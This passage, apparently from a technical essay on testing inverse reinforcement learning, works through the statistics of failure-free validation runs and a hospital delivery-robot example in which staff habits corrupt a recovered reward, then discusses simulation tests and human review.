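For 100 runs, this is 2.95%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07 runs, rounded up to 299. The last column of the table shows how often a procedure whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 would pass.

| Runs, all without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance that a procedure with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
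| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 94% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 74% |

Even a very good procedure would fail the 299-run test about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants to allow one failure needs 473 runs and must choose this plan before testing starts. If the developer plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, a procedure with a true failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

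Runs count as independent only if each has new demonstrations, new corruption and a new recovered reward. Training five agents on each of 60 recovered rewards gives 300 agents but only 60 tests of the recovery procedure. If none of the 60 tests fails, up to 4.9% of recovered rewards could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

The figures also apply only to the kinds and severities of error that the developer simulated. Testing four kinds of error at three levels of severity would take 12 × 299 = 3,588 runs. Requiring a pass in all 12 conditions does not increase the risk of approving a bad procedure, but a procedure that fails once in 1,000 runs in every condition would pass all of them only about 3% of the time. A developer could reasonably reserve the strictest standard for errors that are likely or harmful.

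### A delivery robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry samples from a clinic to a laboratory. The route through the north corridor is 40 metres long, and the route around it is 60 metres. The true reward is −1 for every 10 metres. Staff steer the robot by remote control for 1,000 deliveries. They would normally choose routes by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, taking the shorter one 88% of the time. But builders closed the north corridor last year, and the staff still avoid it out of habit, taking it in only 10% of deliveries.

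The IRL algorithm correctly learns the penalty per metre from other trips, and it can also give each corridor its own reward. Distance alone predicts log-odds of 2 in favour of the north corridor, but the observed log-odds are −2.2. The algorithm accounts for the difference by adding a penalty of 4.2 for entering the north corridor, equal to the penalty for walking another 42 metres. An agent trained on this reward travels 20 metres farther than necessary on every delivery.

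The developer, who knows nothing about the builders, counts a run as a failure if a trial agent loses more than 1 unit of reward, or 10 metres, on any regular trip. The agents train in the current layout and in several altered ones. For each kind of error, the developer requires 299 runs without a failure.

To simulate random noise, the developer replaces 20% of route choices with coin flips. The simulated staff now take the north corridor 18% of the time instead of 10%. The algorithm infers weaker preferences overall, with penalties of 0.71 per 10 metres and 2.9 for the corridor. But the corridor penalty is still equivalent to about 41 metres, so the trial agents choose the same routes as before. With 1,000 deliveries, sampling error is too small to change this, and the procedure passes. Every trial agent avoids the north corridor, and this counts as correct because the test uses the first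 reward to score them.

To simulate a shared habit, the developer picks one of the hospital's ten main corridors at random in each run. Each corridor saves 20 metres on some regular trip, but all the simulated staff use the chosen one only 10% of the time on that trip. The algorithm gives the chosen corridor a false penalty of 4.2, so the trial agent takes the longer route and the run fails. A run passes only when the developer picks the north corridor, because the simulated staff already avoid it and the habit changes nothing. The procedure therefore fails the test overall, even though it passes the runs that simulate the real habit.

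The altered layouts also expose milder habits. If the staff still take a corridor 60% of the time, its false penalty is 1.6, equivalent to 16 metres. In the present layout, an agent still takes the corridor because it saves 20 metres. But if a new door makes the other route only 12 metres longer, the agent chooses that route and loses 1.2 in true reward.

### Evidence that would reveal the habit

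The developer now knows that a shared habit could corrupt the reward, but not whether the staff have one. Perhaps patients sleep along the north corridor and the staff are right to keep the robot away. Recording more deliveries of the same kind would not help the developer find out.

Simulation can confirm this before anyone collects more data. Wilson and Collins suggest simulating behaviour from each rival model, fitting every model to each dataset and counting how often the correct one fits best. In a noisy version of their slot-machine task, this method identified the most complex of five models only 30% of the time. In the hospital, a model that includes a habit and one that includes a real dislike of the corridor predict the same choices, so which one fits better would be a matter of chance.

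Another of their examples suggests how to tell a habit from a preference. A simulated player favours the left-hand machine regardless of what it pays. Adding this bias to the model greatly improves the estimates of the player's learning rate and β. This works because the better machine is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The developer likewise needs to vary something that would affect a habit and a preference differently.

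New staff could provide one. If people who joined after the repairs take the north corridor in about 88% of deliveries, the older staff's avoidance is probably a habit. If the newcomers avoid it too, there may be a good reason, or they may have copied their colleagues.

The developer could also close the 60-metre route for a day, leaving only a 100-metre alternative. A corridor penalty of 4.2 predicts that the staff will then use the north corridor in about 86% of deliveries. If most of them still go around it, the recovered reward cannot be right, but if they switch, the result fits both explanations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a systematic way to choose such changes. In a set of 100 mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by its selection rule worked as well as 100 collected by cycling through the mazes. But the method assumes an optimal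 demonstrator, so it would not detect a habit by itself.

If the developer already suspects a particular bias, the algorithm can estimate it together with the preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for a simulated person who ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Its model allowed for giving in to temptation and assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

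The easiest approach is to ask the staff why they avoid the corridor. If they say they don't want to wake sleeping patients, that is a reason to keep the penalty for using it, whereas mentioning the builders only explains the habit.

### Relying on people instead

No simulated test can rule out an error that nobody thought to simulate, a false preference already present in the first reward, or a failure in an environment outside the stated set. An agent more capable than any in the trials may also find something to exploit. Running the test more times does not reduce these risks.

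The main argument for spending effort on human review is that one conversation with the staff could settle a question that 3,588 simulated recoveries cannot. People are also used to explaining each other's mistakes. In a study by Evans and colleagues, participants saw a simulated person set out for the café and end up at the doughnut shop, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. But they had already seen the same person go to the café on earlier trips, a clue that a reviewer with only the hospital's recordings would not have.

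Further feedback can help correct a reward as well as find faults in it, but the corrected reward needs its own trials, as the glucose-monitoring result shows. For the hospital, the sensible order is to question the staff first, correct the reward if necessary, and then use simulation to look for the effects of random errors and changed layouts. Simulation is well suited to studying these effects, which staff would find hard to judge from recordings.
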